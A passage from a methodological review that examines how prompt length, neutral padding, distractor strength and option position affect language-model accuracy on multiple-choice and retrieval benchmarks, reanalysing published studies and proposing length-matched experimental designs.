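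But as Liu describes the task, the rivals also make the question unanswerable, because nothing in the prompt marks 4821 as the right code and another river code as wrong. With k rivals, a model can do no better than divide its probability evenly among k + 1 codes, which produces a loss of ln(k + 1). That loss is 0.69 with one rival and 1.79 with five, about half of the measured losses. With 50.5 rivals it is about 3.9, compared with the model's median loss of 4.76 at 32,000 tokens. Much of what Liu calls competition is therefore ambiguity that no model could resolve.

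A proper multiple-choice question differs because a distractor is wrong for a reason that a capable model can find. Liu's results are good evidence that neutral text lowers accuracy only slightly in simple retrieval, but much weaker evidence of how much a longer list of wrong but distinguishable options would lower it.

### Models from 2026

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before unchanged benchmark questions. They used ten different paddings and twenty answers per question in each condition, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA, average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points for six of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, which gained 0.3 and 0.6 points. The two exceptions were Mistral-Large-3, which lost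 3.6 and 3.0 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 2.3 and 8.5.

These averages conceal changes on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang define instability as

instability = average of |Δ_i| over all questions

where Δ_i is the change in accuracy on question i. They subtract the amount that random variation between answers would produce. GPT-5.4's average on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points, but its instability was 4.6 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 26 points on average. Other questions became easier and hid much of the loss. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro.

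Ten tokens of padding were enough to cause some of this instability. For GPT-5.4, the changes with 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes at 10,000. Part of the apparent effect of length on a single question may be that question's sensitivity to any change in the prompt. A small set of questions with one padding each could therefore give a misleading estimate of the effect of length, even for a model whose true average effect is near zero.

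A longer prompt can also lower a reasoning model's accuracy by shortening its reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, clearly labelled as old data, before a problem. Every model they tested wrote a shorter chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Olympiad mathematics | GPQA | Reasoning tokens on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 85.1% → 82.1% | 12,364 → 6,939 |
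| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 84.1% → 82.6% | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 78.3% → 57.6% | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 89.6% → 89.6% | 12,927 → 10,922 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 81.6% → 78.0% | 11,121 → 7,619 |

This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so differences of two or three points could be noise, but the 21-point loss for gpt-oss-120b is too large to be noise. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found a loss of only 2.1 points for the same model on the same benchmark, using 10,000 tokens of made-up words as padding and low reasoning effort. Rodionov and colleagues used longer padding, different text and very high reasoning effort, so we can't tell from these two results which of these changes caused the larger loss.

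To find out why the reasoning got shorter, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of padding in the prompt. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The earlier reasoning was the same under every prompt, so the longer prompt itself made the model more likely to stop. Words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often precede a check of the answer, became rarer. Among the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

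Training changes the size of the effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, found that adding documents that did not contain the answer cut scores by 30% to 40% in one test. After training on questions with irrelevant documents, the model lost only 10%. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on padded problems. Afterward, 32,000 tokens of padding barely shortened its reasoning but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. A length effect measured on one model is therefore a poor basis for correcting another model's scores, even when the two are the same size.

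In a current model with reasoning off, prompt length alone probably explains little of a large accuracy drop between 4 and 100 options. When the options are Korean sentences, that increase adds about 2,100 tokens, far less than the 10,000 made-up words that moved most averages by around two points or less. This is less clear with reasoning on, since a few hundred tokens of padding can already shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

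### Where the question sits

Lengthening a prompt can also change the position of the question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school mathematics problems either in the middle or at the end of the prompt, with three kinds of surrounding text. At 64,000 tokens of encyclopedia and news prose, MiMo-v2-Flash was 2 points more accurate when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. When the surrounding text consisted of other mathematics problems with worked solutions, it was 88 points less accurate with the problem in the middle. With encyclopedia and news prose, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points in the middle at 8,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000. Each result is based on 50 problems, or up to twice that where the researchers combined two runs, so only the large differences are reliable.

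When the problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the wrong answers from the five models in the initial set matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. When it was at the end, 22% did, which may largely reflect coincidence, since many answers are small whole numbers. Padding that contains questions can also lower accuracy on multiple-choice tests, even when the real question comes last. When 8,000 tokens of unanswered questions came before a four-option science question, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did without padding. The researchers suspect that the models confused the formats.

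### Longer prompts that raise accuracy

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the whole prompt twice. Across seven models with reasoning off, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at naming the 25th person in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%.

Repeating the prompt probably helps because these models process text in one direction, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. In the second copy of the prompt, every option comes after a full copy of the question. The gains were indeed larger when the options came first. Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated version, and this brought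 no improvement, so the gains came from the content of the added text rather than its length.

Meaningless text can help too, depending on where it goes. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised accuracy on four families of tasks, while the same text before the question did not. With its reasoning suppressed, Kimi K2.5 went from 28.7% to 39.2% on systems of equations after writing 25 dots, and to 45.8% after counting to 25. The extra tokens apparently let the model do computation it would otherwise do in its written reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with such tokens than without them.

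Adding filler after the question to lengthen a prompt with few options might therefore raise the model's accuracy on that prompt. Comparing it with an equally long prompt that has more options would then exaggerate the direct effect of option count.

### What neutral padding would have to be

Padding is neutral if it affects accuracy only by making the prompt longer. To show that padding is neutral, an experimenter has to rule out the other ways the text could affect accuracy. Choosing text because it leaves accuracy unchanged wouldn't work, since that would assume that length does no harm.

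Ordinary visible prose is better padding to start with than whitespace or masked tokens, because training data contains long stretches of it. The padding should not contain answer labels, statements that could serve as an answer, or any questions, including a copy of the real one. It should come first, followed by the question and then its options. Text between the question and the options increases the distance between them, and text after the options may let the model do extra computation before it answers.

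Calls with long prompts can also fail for technical reasons. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), calls to Claude returned errors about 12% of the time at 9,000 tokens, 35% at 20,000 and 60% at 35,000. The accuracy analysis used only the successful calls. Counting the failures as wrong answers would have made accuracy appear to fall steeply with length, when the cause was a faulty connection or a usage limit. For reasoning models, it also helps to record the number of reasoning tokens, because accuracy may drop when a model stops checking its work.

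When one kind of padding lowers accuracy, the cause could be its content rather than its length, so the best available test is to compare several unrelated kinds of padding at the same length. If they all lower accuracy by the same amount, length is a plausible cause. If the drops differ, as they did when Lee and Son padded lists of options, at least some of the drop comes from the content of the padding.

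## What do padding experiments show?

A padding experiment supplies the measurement that a plain sweep lacks, which is accuracy on a short list in a long prompt. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Build the prompts with the largest option count and measure their length with the tested model's own tokenizer.
2. Add padding before the question in each 4-option prompt until it is as long as a 100-option prompt. On the Korean task, that takes 2,128 tokens.
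3. Keep the question, the options, their order, their labels and the model's settings unchanged.
4. Run the same questions in three conditions: the short list without padding, the short list with padding, and the long list.

The score on the padded short list splits the total effect into a length effect and a direct effect of option count.

The tokenizer chosen in step 1 affects how closely the prompts match in length. In *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of how models interpret ambiguous phrases, the same block of filler produced prompts of about 136,671 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 153,552 for a Qwen model. Padding that makes two prompts equal in length for one model can therefore leave them 12% apart for another.

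Some experimenters instead add the same block of padding at every option count. The gap between the padded and unpadded curves is the effect of the block at each count. But the padded prompts still get longer as options are added, so the slope of the padded curve combines the effects of count and length, as the unpadded slope does. Separating the two effects requires comparing a padded prompt that has few options with an unpadded prompt of the same length that has many.

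### One hundred Korean sentences

Lee and Son added the same padding at every option count. They kept a sentence as a distractor only if three Korean spell checkers all accepted it, and used a misspelled sentence as a target only if all three flagged it. The easy pool contains distractors from the lower two of four difficulty levels, and the full pool contains all four. Without padding, the five models scored as follows.

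| Model | Easy pool, 4 → 100 options | Full pool, 4 → 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100.0% → 99.0% | 98.8% → 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% → 98.1% | 97.3% → 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% → 95.1% | 89.0% → 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% → 80.0% | 92.6% → 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% → 71.4% | 81.2% → 14.0% |

These results suggest that harder distractors can lower accuracy more than a longer list and a longer prompt together. Every model's chance-normalised accuracy was lower with 10 options from the full pool (a 460-token prompt) than with 100 options from the easy pool (a 2,390-token prompt). The gap was under a point for HyperCLOVAX-Think but 17 points for A.X-4.0.

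For padding, Lee and Son used a Korean passage about astronomy, its English translation, rows of symbols such as # and %, and a numbered list of 100 meaningless Korean entries. They put each at the front or back of the prompt, making eight conditions. The numbered list is a questionable filler because its entries have the same numbers as the answer options.

| Padding | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
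|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 2,390 | 285 | 3,084 |
| Korean prose | 2,910 | 5,010 | 2,934 | 5,733 |
| English prose | 2,244 | 4,344 | 2,268 | 5,067 |
| Symbols | 2,671 | 4,772 | 2,693 | 5,492 |
| Numbered Korean list | 1,916 | 4,016 | 1,937 | 4,736 |

The published token count for Korean prose with four options from the full pool is 2,394. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2,934, because the passage adds 2,649 tokens at all the other option counts in that pool.

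In the easy pool, padding with Korean prose or with symbols makes the 4-option prompt longer than the unpadded 100-option prompt, while the other two fillers leave it 146 and 474 tokens short. In the full pool, no filler reaches the required 3,084 tokens. Korean prose falls 150 tokens short, and the numbered list falls 1,147 short.

The bigger obstacle is that Lee and Son published the padded 4-option results only as a graph. Their numbers for individual fillers are all for 100 options, so they measure the effect of adding 1,650 to 2,650 tokens to a prompt that is already long. Splitting the total effect between option count and prompt length requires the numbers for padded 4-option prompts.

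Lee and Son mainly summarize the padding results by the range, which is the difference between a model's best and worst change in accuracy across the eight conditions. A small range means that the choice of filler matters little, but the added length could still reduce accuracy. If all eight conditions lowered a model's accuracy by exactly 30 points, the range would be zero. The range therefore has to be read alongside the changes from the unpadded baseline. Lee and Son give the worst change for each filler, and adding the range to the worst of these gives the best change in any condition.

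| Model, 100 options | Easy pool, worst and best change | Full pool, worst and best change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.0 and 0.0 | +1.1 and +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 and +3.2 | −0.2 and +13.5 |
| A.X-4.0 | −1.9 and +1.3 | −4.7 and +0.2 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | −48.2 and −0.9 | −17.2 and +4.7 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | −19.1 and −0.2 | −2.8 and +3.0 |

Every condition lowered the accuracy of HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE on the easy pool, but the smallest losses were under a point. So in this case the range did not hide a large loss common to all fillers.

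The smaller changes are less trustworthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 98.1% on the easy pool, so a gain of 3.2 points would take it above 100%. The paper contains two unpadded accuracies for Gemini 3 Pro on the full pool, 85.7% and 82.7%, and the model's apparent gain from padding may depend on which one Lee and Son subtracted.

A.X-4.0 on the full pool is probably the most useful case, because its accuracy of 57% leaves room for a loss. Its largest drop was 4.7 points, after 1,983 tokens of English prose were added. If that drop came entirely from length and grew in proportion to it, the 2,799 tokens in the 96 extra options would lower accuracy by about 7 points, compared with the total fall of 32 points from 4 to 100 options. This estimate assumes that tokens added to an already long prompt do as much harm as the tokens that made it long. If the harm levels off early, the effect of length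 is larger than estimated.

### HyperCLOVAX and the English passage

On questions with 100 easy options, English prose padding lowered HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy from 80% to about 32%. The Korean original of the passage has the same meaning and is a third longer in cl100k_base tokens, but it lowered accuracy only to about 71%. Both results are for the position where that passage lowered accuracy more.

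That count may be misleading, since a tokenizer designed for Korean could need fewer tokens for the Korean passage than the English one. But length is a poor explanation, because going from 4 to 100 options added about as much text as the English passage did, along with 96 distractors, and lowered this model's score by only 19 points. The more likely cause is the sudden switch to English in a prompt that is otherwise Korean. Liu compared whitespace with neutral text and found that fillers of equal length can have very different effects.

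In a separate analysis of the same model, pool and filler, accuracy fell to 64.9%, a loss of 15 points rather than 48. Lee and Son don't explain the difference. The 64.9% can't be the average of the front and back positions, because accuracy would then have to rise in the other position, and every condition lowered this model's accuracy. It is probably the result for the less harmful position. If so, moving the same passage from one end of the prompt to the other changed accuracy by 33 points without changing the prompt's length.

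### Lists of up to 640 options

Lin and colleagues tested longer options and longer lists. Their main experiments used 200 questions from each of six datasets. They repeated the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions, each asking the model to choose among passages. As the number of options rose from 5 to 160, Phi-4-mini's score fell from 88.0% to 28.7%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Qwen3-30B's from 99.3% to 91.2%.

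The experiment on MIMIC, a medical diagnosis task, went up to 640 options and added GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models scored about 9% or less with 640 options.

GPT-5.4's results are close to the option-count law that Khan and colleagues fitted to a far smaller model. Fitted only to GPT-5.4's scores at 5 and 160 options, the law has a slope of 0.80 and predicts 66% at 320 options and 53% at 640. Both predictions are within about four points of the measured scores, roughly the error expected with 200 questions. But this fit doesn't rule out a length effect, because going from 5 to 640 options adds about 74,000 tokens, and a steady decline in score with length would make the slope steeper. Lin and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4 with padding.

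They ran the three open models with padding on HotpotQA and MIMIC. The padding was 5 to 160 repetitions of a 47-token English passage that describes itself as background text with no relevant information. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at three of the six published lengths.

| Dataset and model | No padding | +235 tokens | +1,880 tokens | +7,520 tokens | Published average change |
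|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini | 72.0% | +7.0 | +7.0 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-30B | 99.0% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| MIMIC, Phi-4-mini | 35.0% | −5.5 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −3.6 |
| MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | −3.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| MIMIC, Qwen3-30B | 80.0% | −2.5 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |

The reported averages range from +6.4 to −6.5, but averaging the six published lengths gives +5.8 to −6.6. The reported averages fit seven lengths, so the table is probably missing a column.

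Padding did not visibly lower accuracy on HotpotQA. On MIMIC, all 18 padded scores are below their baselines. Each set of six scores shares a baseline, so this is weaker evidence than 18 independent losses, but it suggests that padding did lower accuracy. The losses don't grow much with length, though. Llama had lost 8.5 points by 1,880 tokens and had lost no more at 7,520. Phi had already made its full 7-point gain on HotpotQA at 235 tokens, so the gain seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt.

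The padding is also too short to match the length of the added options. Going from 5 to 160 options adds about 13,980 tokens on HotpotQA, where the average option has 90.2 tokens, and about 18,040 on MIMIC. The longest padding is 54% of that length on HotpotQA and 42% on MIMIC, so a loss that begins at 10,000 tokens would not appear in the results.

Lin and colleagues also don't state how many options the padded prompts contained. Phi scored 85% on MIMIC with 5 options and 9% with 160, but its baseline in the padding experiment was 35%, which matches neither. The padded prompts may have had an intermediate number of options, or their wording may have differed from that of the main sweep. Without the option count, readers can't match these results to a specific combination of option count and prompt length, or use them with the sweep's results to divide the total effect between the two.

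The prompt lengths are uncertain too. In five of the six datasets, the published total at N = 160 is within 20 tokens of 160 times the average option length, which leaves almost no room for the instructions and the question. On MIMIC, for example, the total is 18,641 tokens, and the options account for about 18,624. But in another test by the same team, MIMIC prompts with five options contain 3,688 tokens, mostly instructions and patient information. The published totals therefore seem to count only the options, and the real MIMIC prompts at N = 160 were probably around 22,000 tokens long.

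### Longer options instead of padding

That other test varied the length of the distractors. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B short or long distractors on MIMIC at the same six option counts, with these average prompt lengths:

| Options | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short distractors | 3,688 | 3,990 | 4,597 | 5,810 | 8,240 | 13,120 |
| Long distractors | 3,866 | 4,382 | 5,426 | 7,518 | 11,693 | 20,075 |

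This test adds the extra tokens inside the option list, as a real option-count sweep does, and the model can't ignore them as background text. At 160 options, the long prompts are 53% longer than the short ones. At five options, the difference is only 178 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of length when there are few options.

Lin and colleagues report that lengthening the distractors did not consistently lower accuracy as adding options did. They published the accuracies only as a graph, so the size of any length effect is hard to judge. A longer description can also make a wrong diagnosis easier to reject, which could offset some of the harm from the longer prompt. The test would isolate the effect of length better if the extra words carried no new information about the diagnosis.

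### The shrinking score margin

Lin and colleagues also measured how close the models came to choosing a distractor. They took the log-probability of each option's number as the model's answer, then subtracted the highest distractor's log-probability from the correct option's. This margin is negative when a distractor is more probable than the correct option.

On HotpotQA, they divided the scores by the number of tokens in the answer, since higher option numbers can take more tokens. As the number of options increased from 5 to 160, the margin fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini.

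The correct option's score fell sharply while the strongest distractor's score stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models lose confidence in the correct option as the list grows. But the same pattern could arise because the probabilities of all the answers can't add up to more than 1, so adding options tends to reduce every option's share. For the strongest distractor, this reduction can be roughly canceled out because the strongest of 159 distractors is usually stronger than the strongest of 4. The correct option's score has no such offset.

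The margin doesn't separate the effect of option count from the effect of prompt length either when the prompts grow with the list of options. It would be more useful in a padding experiment, where it could show that a model is getting closer to a wrong answer before its accuracy changes.

### A preference for early positions

Both studies found that some models increasingly choose options near the top as the list grows. With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think made 71% of its choices from the first 20 positions and EXAONE made about 60%. The two Gemini models each made between 13% and 16% of their choices from those positions.

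Lee and Son compare these choices with the positions where the correct sentences appeared, which is necessary because those sentences were not evenly spread. On the easy pool, Gemini 3 Pro was right 99% of the time but chose from the first 20 positions only 12% of the time, so correct sentences appeared there much less often than the 20% expected from random shuffling. A gap that large would be very unlikely with 1,000 independent shuffles, so the position results may come from far fewer distinct shuffles.

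HyperCLOVAX-Think's preference for the first 20 positions alone limits its accuracy on the full pool. If 12% of the correct sentences are in those positions and the model makes only 29% of its choices elsewhere, it can score at most about 41%, and it scored 21%.

On the easy pool, EXAONE's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points with each tenth of the list, from nearly 100% when the correct sentence was at the top to a little under 50% when it was at the bottom. Most of its 28-point loss between 4 and 100 options therefore came from correct sentences late in the list. This position effect is easy to overlook because EXAONE chose the first ten positions only 2 points more often than it should have.

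EXAONE's score seems to depend on how many other options come before the correct one. Sentences late in the list are also further from the start of the prompt, but the padding results make it unlikely that this distance is the cause. Korean prose at the front of the prompt pushes every sentence back by more than the length of the whole list, yet it never lowered EXAONE's score on the easy pool by more than 5 points.

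In the MIMIC sweep with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices in the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering so that the first option had the highest number, but the preference for the top remained, so the models weren't simply favouring small numbers. When they kept the distractors fixed and moved only the correct option, the models had more trouble finding it in later positions, especially in long lists.

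Other experiments suggest that this preference depends on the model and the task. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) asked models to pick from 48 songs, with no wrong answer. Most models spread their choices almost evenly, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the top of the list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models had less position bias on multiple-choice tests, and that almost all models became less biased when prompted to think step by step.

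If position causes much of the loss, showing the same options in several orders should recover some of it. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 160 options. They collected the model's choices under different orders, then asked it to pick among those choices. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%. But when they repeated the procedure with five random seeds, accuracy for the same model, dataset and option count averaged 54.4%, which is no improvement. They don't reconcile the two figures.

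### Why an easy baseline can hide harm

Four-option questions are often so easy that models get nearly all of them right. Padding such a prompt can weaken a model's preference for the correct option without changing its answer. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that they barely reflect a real change.

Suppose a longer prompt divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, regardless of the number of options. A model that behaved this way would score as follows.

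| Options | Short prompt | Long prompt | Points lost to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 |

In a padding experiment, accuracy is 99.5% with four options, 98.7% when the four-option prompt is padded to the length of the 100-option prompt, and 52.5% with 100 options. By this comparison, length accounts for 0.8 points of the 47-point fall and option count for the other 46. The 0.8 points is the correct effect of length at four options, but length matters much more at 100 options, where shortening the prompt would raise accuracy by 22.5 points if it were possible without changing the options' content. A crossed design can show that the effect of length depends on option count because it tests several lengths at each count.

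The example uses odds because equal changes in odds produce unequal changes in accuracy. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that, in experiments on human judgement, two influences that add up on one scale can appear to interact on another.

Ceiling effects have caused similar errors in psychology. When people watch a rapid stream of items for two targets, they often miss the second if it closely follows the first. Researchers disagreed about whether a harder first target makes this worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviewed those experiments and found that accuracy curves converged near 100% in every experiment that showed such an effect and in none of the experiments that didn't. The ceiling had reduced the gap between the curves at one end, so a constant difference looked like a changing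 one.

But a high baseline doesn't prove that padding caused hidden harm. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* describes a dispute over a failed replication of a study on moral judgement. One side blamed a ceiling effect because many participants had given the highest possible rating. Other researchers analysed the same data and concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure.

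The evidence on reasoning models suggests that easy questions are less sensitive to padding. Rodionov and colleagues found losses mainly on medium and hard olympiad problems, so an experimenter who padded only questions like their easy ones would have seen almost no effect.

Accuracy also has a floor. Adding English prose lowered HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy by 48 points on the easy pool and 17 on the full pool. Lee and Son suggest that the easy pool allows shortcuts that break down when English text appears. But the model's accuracy on the full pool was only 21% to begin with, so it could not have fallen by 48 points there. The two losses are similar in terms of odds, because the English prose divided the odds of a correct answer by about 9 on the easy pool and about 6 on the full pool. Most of the apparent difference between the pools could come from measuring the losses in percentage points.

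Some results from the two padding studies therefore deserve much more weight than others. Qwen3-30B's unchanged 99% on HotpotQA is weak evidence about the effect of length. Llama-3.1-8B started at 86.5% there and A.X-4.0 at 57% on the full Korean pool, so a loss could have shown up in either model's score. With padding, Llama gained slightly and A.X-4.0 lost at most 4.7 points, whereas each lost more than 30 points when options were added. These results support both studies' conclusion that length alone does not explain the large falls. They don't show that length is harmless, particularly on MIMIC, where Llama lost up to 8.5 points from padding less than half as long as the extra options.

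### Padding tests on harder tasks

Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *CURATOR*, padded a task on which performance was already well below the ceiling. They used a 4.5-billion-parameter decision model from Perplexity that takes a question and a list of sentences and classifies each sentence by whether it supports the answer. Three sentences in every list were correct, so the model was not choosing a single option.

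Dasgupta and colleagues measured the probability that a supporting sentence ranks above a distractor. Random guessing gives 0.5 at any list length, so the score needs no correction for chance. It fell from 0.800 with 8 sentences to 0.652 with 128. Adding 14,000 irrelevant tokens to the 128-sentence prompt raised it to 0.690, and padding at the other list lengths also had smaller effects than adding sentences did. The test used only 15 questions, and as they point out, the longer lists also contained different distractors. The results are consistent with the two larger studies but add little evidence.

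The same team then trained the model on lists of 8 to 128 sentences. Its score no longer fell as the list grew. It was 0.910 with 8 sentences and 0.954 with 256, twice the longest list in training. So the original model's decline was not an inevitable result of long lists or long prompts. Training could have made the model better at handling either one, so the improvement doesn't show which caused the decline.

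Length-matched text can also lower accuracy considerably. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model competition mathematics problems, each with four wrong solutions. The model solved 15.5% of them, compared with 27.7% when it saw only the problem. The drop may not be due to the wrong solutions misleading the model, because accuracy was still 16.4 points below that of a fresh attempt when Farmanfarmaian replaced them with length-matched solutions to unrelated problems. The difference between the two kinds of solution was too small to be conclusive.

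This control doesn't isolate length either. Of the 192 wrong answers the model gave after reading unrelated solutions, 104 matched an answer in one of those solutions, so the model was probably copying at least some of them. In an option-count experiment, padding like this would lower accuracy on the short list for reasons that have little to do with length, which would make the direct effect of option count look smaller than it is.

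## Can the number of options change while the prompt length stays fixed?

Yes, but only if something else in the prompt changes too. If the options are t tokens long on average and the prompt also contains F tokens of filler, its length is

L = L0 + N × t + F

When N rises and L stays the same, either the options or the filler must get shorter. The alternative is to list the same options every time and change how many of them the model may choose. That leaves four ways to build a length-matched design:

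- Extension: give the options in shorter lists more text of their own.
- Filler: spread neutral text between the options in shorter lists.
- Shortening: start with long options and cut them down as N grows.
- Eligible subset: list every option in every prompt, but allow the model to choose from only N of them.

Another filler design compares a 100-option prompt with a 4-option prompt padded to the same length by one block of filler before the question.

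### A budget of 2,400 tokens

Suppose every prompt must be 2,400 tokens long, and the instructions and question take up 200. The remaining 2,200 tokens can hold 100 sentences of 22 tokens each, about the size of the easier Korean prompts that Lee and Son used.

| Design | 4 options | 20 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 4 × 550 tokens | 20 × 110 tokens | 100 × 22 tokens |
| Filler | 4 × (22 + 528 filler) | 20 × (22 + 88 filler) | 100 × 22 tokens |
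| Shortening | 4 × 550 tokens | 20 × 110 tokens | 100 × 22 tokens |
| Eligible subset | 100 × 22 tokens, 4 eligible | 100 × 22 tokens, 20 eligible | 100 × 22 tokens, all eligible |

Extending and shortening the options give the same token counts, but extending changes the options in the short lists, while shortening changes those in the long lists. In the last design, the eligibility marks put the prompt slightly over the token budget. The excess is the same at each N if both marks have the same number of tokens.

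Two designs with the same number of options and the same prompt length can still give very different results. If the task is to find one misspelled sentence, an experimenter could lengthen the options by grouping the same 100 sentences into 4 options of 25 sentences, 20 options of 5, or 100 options of 1. The model then has to check all 100 sentences every time, and only the precision of its answer changes.

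Suppose the model finds the misspelled sentence 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. With four groups, a wrongly chosen sentence is in the right group 24 times out of 99, so accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 24/99 = 77%. Accuracy is 71% with 20 groups and 70% with 100 single sentences. Chance-normalised accuracy is 70% in all three cases, so option count appears to have no effect.

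With filler, the same model has only 4 sentences to check at N = 4. If it behaves like the count-limited model described earlier, it scores 95%, 91% and 70%, and its chance-normalised accuracy falls from 93% to 70%. The two designs give different results because the number of competing sentences grows with N in the filler design and stays at 99 in the other. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether "more options" means more competing material or a finer division of the same material.

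### More documents, same length

The best-known length-matched experiment uses extension, with documents in place of answer options. Levy and colleagues started from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They used 2,417 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. Between 2 and 4 of these contain the necessary facts, and the rest cover related topics. The experimenters built the shorter lists as follows:

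1. They kept all the supporting paragraphs and removed distractors, leaving 15, 10 or 8 documents, or only the supporting ones. Each list contained every document from the shorter lists.
2. They extended the remaining paragraphs with the text before and after them on their Wikipedia pages, until the prompt had its original number of tokens.
3. They kept the supporting information at similar positions in the prompt.

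The models tested were a small and a large version of each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. They were scored on F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Without any documents, the models scored between 0.01 and 0.05, so guessing and memorised answers contributed very little.

Most models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, although the effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2 scored about the same at every document count. Since the prompts were equally long, length can't explain why the other models did worse with more documents. The surrounding text also lowered scores, since the models scored much higher when given only the supporting paragraphs than on any of the length-matched prompts.

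When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the trend reversed, and the large models improved as the number of documents rose. They conclude that distractors confuse the models when they resemble the relevant documents, but not when they are unrelated.

The reversal also exposes a weakness of extension. All the text in the prompts with the fewest documents comes from the supporting documents' pages, while most of the text in the 20-document prompts comes from other pages. In the main experiment, a search retrieved those other pages for their relevance to the question, so they may have been more misleading than further text from the supporting pages. With random distractors, adding documents probably replaced text on the question's topic with unrelated text. Both trends could therefore come from changes in how misleading the text is, even if the number of documents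 has no effect of its own.

All six models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer ones. The experiment used at most 20 documents, while recent sweeps use 100 or 160 options. The models also wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

### Keeping the distractors equally strong

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the strength of the distractors matters when their number and the prompt length stay fixed. Each prompt contained 20 Wikipedia excerpts of about 50 words, one of which held the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest for the question. In the easier condition, the experimenters replaced 15 of those with excerpts that ranked far lower. They also removed any distractor that contained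 the answer.

| Model | Answer excerpt alone | 19 strong distractors | 4 strong and 15 weak distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact answers | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

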